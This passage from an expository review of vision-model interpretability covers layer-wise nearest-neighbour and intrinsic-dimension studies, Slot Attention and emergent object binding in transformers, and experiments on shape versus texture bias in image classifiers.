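Nearest-neighbour analysis avoids the objection because it involves no training. For each image, researchers find the images with the most similar activations in a given layer and check what they have in common. Mahaut and Baroni (2026) did this for four large models in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. Two of them, a vision transformer (ViT) and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt, were supervised classifiers. The other two were DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer that learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it.

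To define low-level similarity, the study measured edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness in 2,000 photographs. For each property, it grouped the 100 highest-scoring photographs, 100 from the middle and the 100 lowest, which gave nine groups. It then calculated what share of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer belonged to at least one of the same groups as the image. If the layer placed images at random, the share would be 15.2%.

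In early layers it was over 48% in all four models. This is what we would expect from the work on single units. If early units respond to edges, colours and textures, then two images with a similar mix of these get similar activations, whatever they depict. Colour mattered in every model, most of all in iGPT. The effect may be weaker for a typical photograph, since the groups over-represent photographs that are very warm, very smooth or otherwise extreme.

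In deeper layers, the share fell considerably in ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2. In iGPT it rose to 51% in the middle layers and then declined only slightly. Mahaut and Baroni attribute these differences to the training objectives. A classifier has to output only a category, so its last layers don't need the background colour. iGPT has to output a pixel, which depends mostly on the pixels nearby. DINOv2 is trained to tell apart images of the same category, which takes finer detail, and its layers are also wide enough to hold both kinds of information. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the four models also differ in size, data and architecture. Still, the two classifiers have very different architectures and both lose the low-level grouping, which suggests that the objective is responsible.

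They also tested for grouping by meaning, using photographs that several people had named. For each image and its neighbours, they divided the number of names in common by the total number of names. This score rose with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was low throughout and highest in the middle. For a photograph of a dog on grass, for example, the neighbours in the early layers of all four models were pictures with green backgrounds. In the middle layers they were four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the dog. In the late layers they were all dogs, often of the same breed, except in iGPT, where they had no clear connection in meaning. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) likewise found that probes for texture categories were most accurate in the middle of iGPT and in the last layer of the other models.

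Later layers are not always less tied to pixels than earlier ones. DINOv2's late layers group images by both meaning and colour, while iGPT's layers become somewhat more semantic with depth and then less so.

Mahaut and Baroni also compared layers directly. They took each image's nearest neighbour in layer A and looked up its rank among the image's neighbours in layer B:

Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) ⟨r_B | r_A = 1⟩,

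where N is the number of images, r is the rank and the brackets denote an average. The value is near 0 if the two layers agree on nearest neighbours and near 1 if they are unrelated. It can differ by direction, which shows when one layer holds information that the other lacks. DINOv2's late layer predicted ViT's layers with values of 0.4 or lower, compared with about 0.6 the other way round. The extra information in DINOv2 may be partly the colours and edges that ViT has dropped.

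In three of the models, neighbourhoods changed gradually from layer to layer, but ConvNeXt was erratic. Its probe for "pizza" reached 100% accuracy early on, fell to 50% for several layers and then repeatedly jumped back up. Some of this may be noise, because the test set contained only about five pizzas, but the same test gave much smoother curves for ViT and iGPT.

### How many dimensions does a layer use?

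The distances between neighbours also give an estimate of a layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe its cloud of points. Photographs of one mug on a turntable have 150,528 pixel values each, but they differ only in the angle of the turntable, so their intrinsic dimension is one. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated a dimension of 19 for a ResNet layer with 512 activations. Compressing the 512 numbers to 19 reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories only from 83.4% to 77.0%.

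The best-known measurements across depth come from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. For each image i, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, giving a ratio μᵢ. If the points lie evenly on a surface of dimension d, the probability that this ratio exceeds m is m⁻ᵈ, and the best estimate of d from N images is

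d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ.

The median ratio shrinks as the dimension grows, from 2 in one dimension to about 1.07 in ten, because a high-dimensional space has far more room just beyond the nearest neighbour.

In 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate usually rose and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units depending on the network, it ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower values in this layer were more accurate. In an untrained network, the estimate stayed nearly flat across layers. In a small network trained on digits with shuffled labels, it rose in the second half instead of falling, so the late fall seems to depend on learning real categories.

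The early rise can't be what it appears to be. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true intrinsic dimension never increases from one layer to the next. Almost all standard layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning that for some constant L,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

Such a map can lower the dimension of the data, for example by flattening a surface into a curve, but it can't raise it. The estimates rise in language models too, where the mismatch with the true dimension is even greater, because a finite vocabulary produces separate points, whose true dimension is zero in every layer.

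*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how the estimated dimension can rise even when the true dimension stays the same. If one coordinate of a flat sheet is multiplied by a large factor, points sampled from the sheet seem to lie along a line, and the estimate is one. A layer that undoes the stretching raises the estimate to two, the sheet's true dimension. Ansuini and colleagues had produced this effect by adding a random amount of overall brightness to each digit image, which cut the estimate for the input from about 13 to about 3. The estimate then rose and fell across the network's layers, which it had not done without the added brightness. The early rise in other networks may also occur because the first layers remove large, irrelevant variations such as brightness.

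Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the published curves actually track how evenly variation spreads over linear directions. An entropy measure of that spread rises and falls with the dimension estimates in both language and vision models. Ansuini and colleagues had rejected a linear explanation because VGG-16's last hidden layer needs about 200 linear directions to cover 90% of its variance, far more than its estimated dimension of 18. They also found similar profiles of linear directions in trained and untrained networks. The two groups used different linear measures, so the disagreement is still open.

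The number of humps also varies. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports two in iGPT instead of one, and they appear at different stages of training.

### Does separating the classes require discarding detail?

Probe error is one measure of how well a layer separates classes. Another is manifold capacity, which Chung and Abbott review. It connects separation to the shape of object manifolds, the clouds of responses that each object produces in the layer. Capacity is the largest number of manifolds, per unit in the layer, that a flat boundary can sort into two arbitrary groups. The limit is two per unit for single points and lower for real manifolds, especially those with a large radius or many dimensions. Small manifolds with many dimensions can have the same capacity as larger ones with few.

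A network can raise its capacity to separate classes by making its responses to images of the same thing more alike. It doesn't have to remove every difference, since one direction in its activation space can separate mugs from bowls while another tracks the mug's rotation. Chung and Abbott describe a possible goal of visual processing as separating classes well while preserving information about pose, position and scale.

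The best evidence that layers discard information comes from *Prune and distill*, by Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022). They sampled 250 units from each convolutional layer of VGG-16 and calculated how much each unit's activation reveals about the part of the image that feeds it. They measured this as I(X; Y)/H(X), the share of the uncertainty about a property X that the activation Y removes. Information about brightness fell from the first layer on. Information about contrast peaked in the third layer, information about edge orientation and corners peaked in the fifth, and each declined after its peak. Information about the category stayed low for the first half of the network and rose steeply near the end.

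Training caused much of this loss. When Muratore and colleagues kept the trained early layers and gave the later ones random weights, information about contrast continued to grow through the convolutional layers. But much of the initial drop in information about edge orientation happened even with random later layers, so the architecture is partly responsible.

These results come from single units in one supervised network. They don't show that the layer as a whole has lost a property, because a property that can't be read from any single unit can still be readable from many units together. Studies that read many units at once often find that detail survives. Muratore and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues (2016) on the visual system of monkeys, in which an object's position, size and pose were easier to read from the highest visual area than from earlier ones. A neural network model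 in that work showed the same pattern. In *From Edges to Depth*, distance from the camera was still readable at layer 12, with an error of about 0.99 metres, although the error was smaller at layer 8.

DINOv2 separates categories well and keeps its low-level grouping, so abstraction doesn't always mean throwing detail away. Supervised classifiers do lose some low-level detail, probably because their training doesn't reward them for keeping it.

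### The most useful layer is often not the last

The last layers of a network can lose distinctions that don't help with its training categories, even if another task needs them. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The less a new dataset resembled the training images, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. Small images with added speckle noise were among the hardest cases. When they trained the whole network further on each new dataset, the last layer became the best again. They suggest that layers closer to the output are more specialised.

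*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 15 vision models and 18 datasets, with nearly 90,000 probes. For a mid-sized DINOv2 model, probing at the best place instead of the last layer's output raised the probe's score by 0.1 percentage points on photographs of flowers and by 8.4 on Quickdraw, a dataset of doodles. Gains tended to be larger on datasets that were harder for the models (a rank correlation of 0.87). These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best place using the test scores. The last layer was still the best depth more often than any other, so middle layers are a better choice mainly for unfamiliar images.

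Where to probe within a layer mattered even more. The best place was inside the MLP block, right after its non-linear function, in 65% of cases, and the layer's usual output in only 6%. A probe inside the block at that point uses the activations of the MLP neurons, which are typically four times as numerous as the dimensions of the residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues suspect that the extra dimensions help keep features separate.

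In nine language models, the best depth for ordinary tasks such as classifying news articles was always between about 50% and 70%. Reading the activations at 60% depth, just before the MLP block, raised average accuracy by 2.4 points over the last layer. A likely reason, which Mahaut and Baroni give for iGPT, is that the last layers have to prepare one specific prediction, here the next piece of a word. This pattern also fits Anthropic's finding that features shared across languages are most common in the middle of the network.

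## Do networks group image patches into objects?

A photograph of a white mug beside a blue bowl has the same four features as one of a blue mug beside a white bowl. A probe might find "white", "blue", "mug" and "bowl" in a layer without revealing which object is white. The binding problem is the task of working out which features belong together, and a network has to solve it to get from features to objects. A vision transformer also has to work out which of its patches show the same object.

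Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, describe a scene by two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which combinations of features occur together as objects. The two photographs have the same F but different O. The binding information in a representation Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

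where H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activations. If the two photographs are the only possible scenes and are equally likely, H(O) is one bit. A layer that only lists features supplies none of it.

A network could get this information in two ways. Its designers could build in a mechanism that divides the image among a few containers, or grouping could emerge in a large transformer trained for a different task.

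### Slot Attention

The best-known built-in mechanism comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It takes a list of numbers xᵢ for each position i in the image, usually from a convolutional network, and returns a small set of lists, the slots, ideally one for each object. The slots start as random draws from a single learned distribution, so any slot can take any object. The module then repeats four steps, three times in the original experiments:

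1. It scores how well each position i matches each slot j, Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D, where k and q are learned linear maps to lists of D numbers.
2. It turns each position's scores into shares that sum to one across the slots, aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
3. It computes a weighted average of the positions for each slot, uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is another learned linear map.
4. A small recurrent network combines uⱼ with the old slot to produce the new one.

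The slots compete because each patch's shares sum to one across slots, so one slot can gain a larger share only if another loses some. Suppose a patch on the mug's handle scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the other. The first slot gets e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 of the patch and the second gets 0.12. In ordinary attention, the proportions sum to one across positions instead, so both slots could draw heavily on the handle. The first slot's new contents are mostly mug, which tends to raise its score on the rest of the mug in the next round. Locatello and colleagues compare this to soft k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting points into groups, but with a learned measure of similarity and a learned update.

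Training requires no labels. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the masks blend the pictures into one image. Training reduces the difference between this image and the original.

The usual score for such models is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the model's grouping of the pixels with the true one. A perfect match scores 100 and a random grouping about 0. Slot Attention scored 98.8 on rendered scenes of simple solids and 91.3 on flat coloured shapes. A version that replaced the competition with an ordinary network scored only about 60 on both.

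### Slots on real photographs

Photographs are much harder. *FORLA* (2025) notes that training slots to reconstruct pixels can work poorly on complex real images, and that recent work on such images trains them to reconstruct the features of a large pretrained model instead. *When Slots Compete* (2026) credits a model called DINOSAUR with bringing object discovery to real scenes in this way. This probably works better because a mug's pixels change with shadows and printed patterns, while its DINO features are more alike across the whole mug. If so, the success of slots on photographs depends partly on structure that the pretrained transformer already has.

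The number of slots also matters. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes two common failures, splitting one object among several slots and putting several objects in one slot. It also points out that the right number depends on the task, since a tree can count as one object or as many branches and leaves. *When Slots Compete* addresses the splitting problem by merging slots whose attention maps overlap.

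Current slot models find objects in photographs, but imprecisely. *Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) reports an average intersection over union of 49.0% with individual objects on Pascal VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs. This was the highest score among the unsupervised methods compared in the paper. Photographs with several objects of the same kind are a harder test. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,587 such photographs selected from COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday scenes. A slot model called SPOT scored an ARI of 35.6 on them.

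Models trained on example masks separate objects better than slot models do. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested several on synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 scanned objects on realistic backgrounds. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) scored an ARI of 84.7, and a model trained on only 151,000 images scored 87.2, compared with 71.1 for the best slot models. The difference was larger on a measure of how closely the masks fit the objects, where SAM scored 69.7 and the best slot model 29.9. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. They also found that evidence is lacking for some of the benefits that motivate slots, such as learning from fewer examples.

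SAM's advantage partly depends on how many masks it is allowed to propose. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) restricted a smaller version of SAM to a fixed number of masks, and that version did worse than the slot models on many datasets. These segmentation models also learned object boundaries from examples, so their success doesn't show that a network would discover objects without such examples.

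### Asking about pairs of patches

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) recounts that DINO models are trained without object masks, yet their attention maps show object boundaries and their patch features cluster by object. This is evidence that some grouping emerges without a built-in mechanism. However, a map that highlights the foreground might still treat two adjacent mugs as one region.

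Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used a more direct test. They trained probes on frozen activations to answer one question about two patches, which they call IsSameObject: do both belong to the same object? The photographs came from ADE20K, in which people have outlined the objects. If x and y are the activations of the two patches, and σ converts any number into a probability, the main probes are

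- linear: σ(Wx + Wy + b)
- diagonal quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b), with W diagonal
- full quadratic: σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores. The diagonal probe multiplies each number in x by the corresponding number in y and weights the products. The full quadratic probe can also multiply numbers at different positions in x and y. W₂ equals W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so swapping the patches doesn't change the answer.

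Multiplying two patches' values can separate pairs from the same object from pairs from different objects when adding them cannot. Suppose the activations along one direction are +1 for every patch of one mug and −1 for every patch of the mug next to it. Two patches of the first mug sum to +2, two of the second to −2, and one of each to 0, so no single cut-off separates the same-mug pairs from the mixed pair. The products are +1, +1 and −1, so a cut-off at 0 separates them.

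In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It also beat probes that first assigned each patch to an object or class and then compared the assignments. Its advantage over the diagonal probe suggests that information about whether two patches belong to the same object is spread across many dimensions rather than stored in a few dedicated ones. Attention computes its relevance scores in the same quadratic form, so later layers could use this information when combining patches. Attention weights in the middle layers correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (about 0.2 at most in the examples shown).

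| Network | Depth of best layer (0–1) | Best probe accuracy | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |
| Always answering "different" | – | 72.6% | – |

The baseline is high because most pairs come from different objects. A single threshold on the distance between two patches' embeddings reaches 77.2%, better than the probe on MAE. The architectures are similar, so Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objective.

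They also made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the middle layers separated the individual cars, but the last layers increasingly treated all the cars as the same. A patch's position also became harder to read in the late layers. This may be why the cars became harder to separate, because only position distinguishes identical patches in a transformer.

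To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of the layer 18 activations that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of each image. They then trained new linear classifiers on the altered activations. Average intersection over union fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for labelling each patch with a category, and from 35.1% to 28.2% for separating individual objects. DINO's training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced that part of each patch's activations with its average over the patch's true object, the score for individual objects rose from its original 35.1% to 37.0%, but the category score fell slightly from its original value.

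The shuffling suggests that the information is useful for segmentation, but scrambling any sizeable part of the activations might hurt segmentation somewhat. Li and colleagues did not test other downstream tasks, such as visual reasoning, and say they have not established that binding causes better performance.

### The signal fades with distance

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well just by linking neighbours. Singal therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with distance for pairs that do belong to the same object. The probability of "same" fits the curve

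P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the floor it approaches. For DINOv3-Large on COCO, λ is about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The nearest pairs have a probability of 0.69, which is 0.26 above the floor. Another 5.5 patches of distance multiplies this excess by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so the curve predicts 0.43 + 0.26 × 0.37 ≈ 0.53. Beyond 15 patches, the measured probability is 0.44, almost at the floor.

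The probe did worst on large objects because more of their patch pairs are far apart. On ADE20K, the share of same-object pairs that it got right fell from 97.5% for objects of 2–4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. At equal distances, its accuracy was nearly the same for objects of different sizes. Partial occlusion made no clear difference once Singal compared objects of similar size.

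The probe was also 12 to 13 points less accurate at recognising that two patches came from different objects when the objects belonged to the same class, such as two mugs, than when they belonged to different classes, such as a mug and a bowl. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance, and it was about twice as large as the gap for plain similarity between activations. Singal concludes that the signal combines local coherence, which has a limited range, with a weaker component that tracks class at any distance.

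Singal accepts that some decay is expected, since neighbouring patches have similar features anyway. The training pairs may add to it. They were split equally between same-object and different-object pairs but were not matched for distance, so the probe could learn that distant patches usually belong to different objects.

The comparison between networks is also limited, because Singal tested only one layer and one probe per model. CLIP showed a similar curve, with λ about 7.6, and MAE showed almost no signal, but a different layer of MAE might have given a different result. The study of depth covers only four layers in each of two DINO models, and the value of λ changes with the probe and with how the distances are grouped. The evidence for the decay itself is stronger than the evidence for its range, because the decay appeared with three kinds of probe and in two datasets.

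### Individual objects, or nearby patches of one class?

Li and colleagues regard the signal as evidence that transformers distinguish individual objects, whereas according to Singal it mostly links nearby patches and patches of the same class. Some of the linking between nearby patches follows the shape of objects. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained probes on images of two identical blobs, so the probes could not use colour or texture to tell them apart. Rotating the patches or rearranging those within a blob broke up the outlines and made the probes less accurate, but they remained far above chance. The probes therefore relied partly on continuous outlines and partly on other cues such as proximity.

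Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads that respond to continuous outlines. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer. These heads, mostly in the first four layers, attend more strongly between neighbouring patches when a curve continues from one to the other. Replacing their outputs with averages often lowered the probes' performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. The heads respond to a real but local grouping cue, and the probe experiments used only artificial shapes.

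To separate the two interpretations, the pairs being compared must match in both class and distance. For example, Sabri and colleagues compared two patches of one zebra with patches of two different zebras, separated by the same distance in the same direction. They measured AUC, the probability that a random same-individual pair scores higher than a random different-individual pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Without matching for distance, proximity alone reached 0.79 on same-category pairs from COCO.

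Across eight transformers, plain similarity between layer outputs reached only 0.55 to 0.63 on held-out photographs, while comparisons inside selected attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81. In attention, each patch's query is compared with the keys of other patches to determine how much information it takes from each, and the values are the information passed on. Queries and keys were best at distinguishing individuals, while values were best at preserving the category.

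Sabri and colleagues summarise where patch i looks by the average position of its attention,

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that patch i gives to patch j and pⱼ is the position of patch j. They call μᵢ the patch's attention address. Patches of one object tend to share an address even if they look different. For different body parts of people in COCO photographs, addresses in DINOv2 separated individuals with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the similarity of layer outputs. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a scene, each had its own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by only 1.0.

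These shared addresses arise partly because keys contain a component that varies smoothly with position. A query can therefore give each row r and column c a score of the form

F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc,

with its own five coefficients. The squared terms allow the score to peak in the middle of the image, for example on one zebra. In 215 photographs, Sabri and colleagues replaced the coefficients of a patch on person A with those of a patch on person B. In the edited head, attention to B minus attention to A went from −0.50 to +0.22. Equally large changes that left the coefficients alone had almost no effect. Grouping patches by these coefficients gave an ARI of 61.5 on the 1,587 COCO photographs, compared with 28.9 for DINOv2's final features and the 35.6 for SPOT.

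These results are strong evidence that some attention heads distinguish individuals by more than class and proximity. But they don't show a lasting code for object identity. After the edit, later heads still attended more to person A, and the groups had imperfect boundaries. The matched pairs also don't test whether patches at opposite ends of a large object stay linked, so Singal's limit on distance may still apply to layer outputs. The most plausible explanation is that transformers distinguish individuals while moving information between patches, but keep less of this distinction in the layer outputs that most probes use.

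The ranking of training methods also changes. MAE came last in Li and colleagues' comparison, but in Sabri and colleagues' its best head matched DINOv3's on the COCO pairs (0.765) and slightly exceeded DINOv2's (0.738). The supervised network fell from second in Li and colleagues' comparison to among the weakest in Sabri and colleagues' (0.625). The two studies used models of different sizes, and Li and colleagues trained a probe on layer outputs, while Sabri and colleagues selected heads and compared patches directly. Still, MAE's weak result on layer outputs doesn't rule out that other parts of the network separate objects.

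### Binding errors in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images still attach features to the wrong objects. Huang and colleagues cite two experiments on this. In one, by Campbell and colleagues, a vision-language model described scenes less accurately as more of the objects shared features. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, models had to describe one cell in a grid of shapes. One answer was "a triangle with an X inside", which combined shapes from two neighbouring cells. Cutting the grid into separate images greatly reduced such errors.

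Huang and colleagues measured where this information might be lost. They made images with 18 coloured shapes each, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape, and ran them through DINOv2-Large. Vision transformers often have a summary token, an extra list of numbers that stands for the whole image. The best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information (which colour goes with which shape) from this token, but a probe that could select among all the patches recovered 92.2%. The two probes recovered the separate colours and shapes about equally well. The summary token therefore records fairly reliably that an image contains something red and something square, but much less reliably whether it contains a red square.

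The high score for patches is less impressive because the shapes did not overlap, so a probe could often find an object's colour and shape together in a single patch without linking distant patches. In a separate test on rendered solids, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that the objects hid more of one another. The share of binding information that probes could read beyond the separate features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%, but the new camera angle may have changed more than occlusion. Singal found no such effect of occlusion, but tested only whether pairs of visible patches belonged together.

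Vision-language models usually receive all the patches, so the poor summary token can't by itself explain their mistakes. The language part of the model may fail to use information that the patches contain, or the image encoder may lose it in more crowded scenes. Probes alone can't show which explanation is right. Higher resolution seems to help. When Huang and colleagues increased CLIP's input from 224 to 336 pixels, the readable share on images of coloured shapes rose from 47.7% to 56.4%.

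### Objects that disappear from view

All of these experiments use still images, so they can't show whether a network continues to represent an object after it goes out of sight, an ability psychologists call object permanence. A test could show a network a video of a red ball rolling behind a box and check whether the ball's colour and likely position can still be read from the activations while the ball is hidden. A network that processes each frame separately can't pass, because the frames where the ball is hidden contain no information about it.

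*When Slots Compete* notes that some slot models for video carry their slots from one frame to the next, which gives them a form of memory. Sabri and colleagues mention one such model, SlotContrast, which uses consistency over time to preserve each object's identity across frames. Preserving identity in this way is weaker than object permanence, since a slot could follow a visible ball perfectly and still lose it behind a box. Sabri and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether pretrained video models track individual objects through attention addresses.

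## Do networks recognise objects by overall shape or by local detail?

Probes can find information about objects in a network's activations even if the network's output doesn't depend on it. Behavioural tests check the output directly. An experimenter changes one property of a picture, such as the arrangement of an object's parts, and sees whether the network still gives it the same label. If a network only pools local features, as Peters and Kriegeskorte described for convolutional networks, it should label a picture "mug" wherever the handle and rim appear in it. If it represents the whole object, the label should depend on how those parts are arranged.

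### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

The best-known test of this kind uses images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made these images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes others, including a bear made of aluminium cans and the outline of an airplane filled with clock faces. People and networks named the object in each picture, and their answers showed whether they had relied on shape or texture.

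People almost always named the shape, while all four networks leaned towards the texture. This result was hard to reconcile with the standard account of edges, parts and objects. Kriegeskorte, who took no part in the study, told Quanta Magazine that it was changing researchers' understanding of how such networks recognise things. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) says that people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture on 70–80% of trials.

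Researchers usually summarise the test with a score called shape bias,

shape bias = S / (S + T),

where S is the number of pictures that a network names by shape and T is the number it names by texture. Any other answer drops out of the score. Suppose network A names 60 of 100 pictures by shape and 40 by texture, while network B names 20 by shape, 5 by texture and gets the other 75 wrong. A's shape bias is 60% and B's is 80%, although B recognises only a third as many shapes. Doshi and colleagues make the general point that the score rises when a network gets better at shape and also when it gets worse at texture.

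*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 pictures of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five top-performing networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, a slight shape bias of about 56%. People were right 87% of the time when told to name the shape and 56% of the time when told to name the texture. The networks weren't given these instructions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' rates for shape and texture combined. On these pictures, the networks' main weakness was failing to recognise the shape, more than preferring texture.

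The score also depends on what surrounds the object. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on a version of the conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. The objects' shapes were the same, but the networks' shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as it does when researchers retrain a network on repainted images to make it use shape.

Silhouette experiments from the same period led to a distinction between local and overall shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled the silhouettes of objects with texture from other objects. Shape seemed to play some role in how a network classified human-made objects, but little or none for animals. In further experiments, changes to the local contour destroyed the network's accuracy but caused people no difficulty. A sawtooth edge, for example,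 alters every short stretch of a mug's outline but leaves its overall form intact. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks use local shape, meaning the relations between nearby edges, but have no access to the shape of the whole object. On this view, showing that a network relies on shape rather than texture does not show that it uses overall shape, because it could be responding only to small pieces of outline.

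### Taking away one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the cue-conflict experiment. First, when style transfer repaints a boat with the texture of a chair, it also carries over some of the chair's colours and contours. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from all positions, so it receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Third, people answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

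The airplane full of clock faces illustrates the first fault. A clock face is round, with hands and numerals, so a network that labels the image "clock" may have correctly recognised a small shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered each in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
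- To disrupt local shape as well, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from written category names, with no icons. The score is relative accuracy, which is accuracy on altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals.

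| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Supervised ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
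| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduces texture, but only 28% when shuffling breaks up local shape. A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should show the opposite pattern, since shuffling leaves the texture within each piece untouched. People also lose the most accuracy when local shape is disrupted, but they keep 76%. With a newer training recipe, the same ResNet-50 architecture keeps 62%, so architecture doesn't fully explain the standard network's fragility. Newer training doesn't always help, as MobileNetV3 shows. CLIP comes closest to people in every column.

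In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the categories where it depended unusually little on local shape, which makes sense given their distinctive surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other kinds of images. Those trained on aerial photographs relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

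The 80% and 28% figures are hard to compare because the two alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape survived similar alterations. By their measure, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might do more damage. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which networks trained on pictures with missing or damaged regions may have learned to handle.

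The gap between people and newer networks also depends on the scoring rule. In the main results, a network's answer counted only if its probability was above 0.5. When the most probable category counted whatever its probability, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people.

A more basic limitation is that high relative accuracy on shuffled pictures doesn't show that a network uses overall shape. A network that examines small pieces separately and ignores their arrangement should lose very little accuracy when the pieces move. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when the photograph is cut into nine shuffled pieces, so it can name most of these objects without their overall arrangement. People can too, probably because a piece 75 pixels wide often contains something recognisable, such as a face. The experiment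 is good evidence against a simple preference for texture and supports Baker and colleagues' claim that networks depend on local shape, but it doesn't show whether any network also recognises objects by their overall shape.

Networks may contain information about shape even when they don't consistently use it to classify objects. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shape features in the deeper layers of such networks.

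### One set of pieces, two animals

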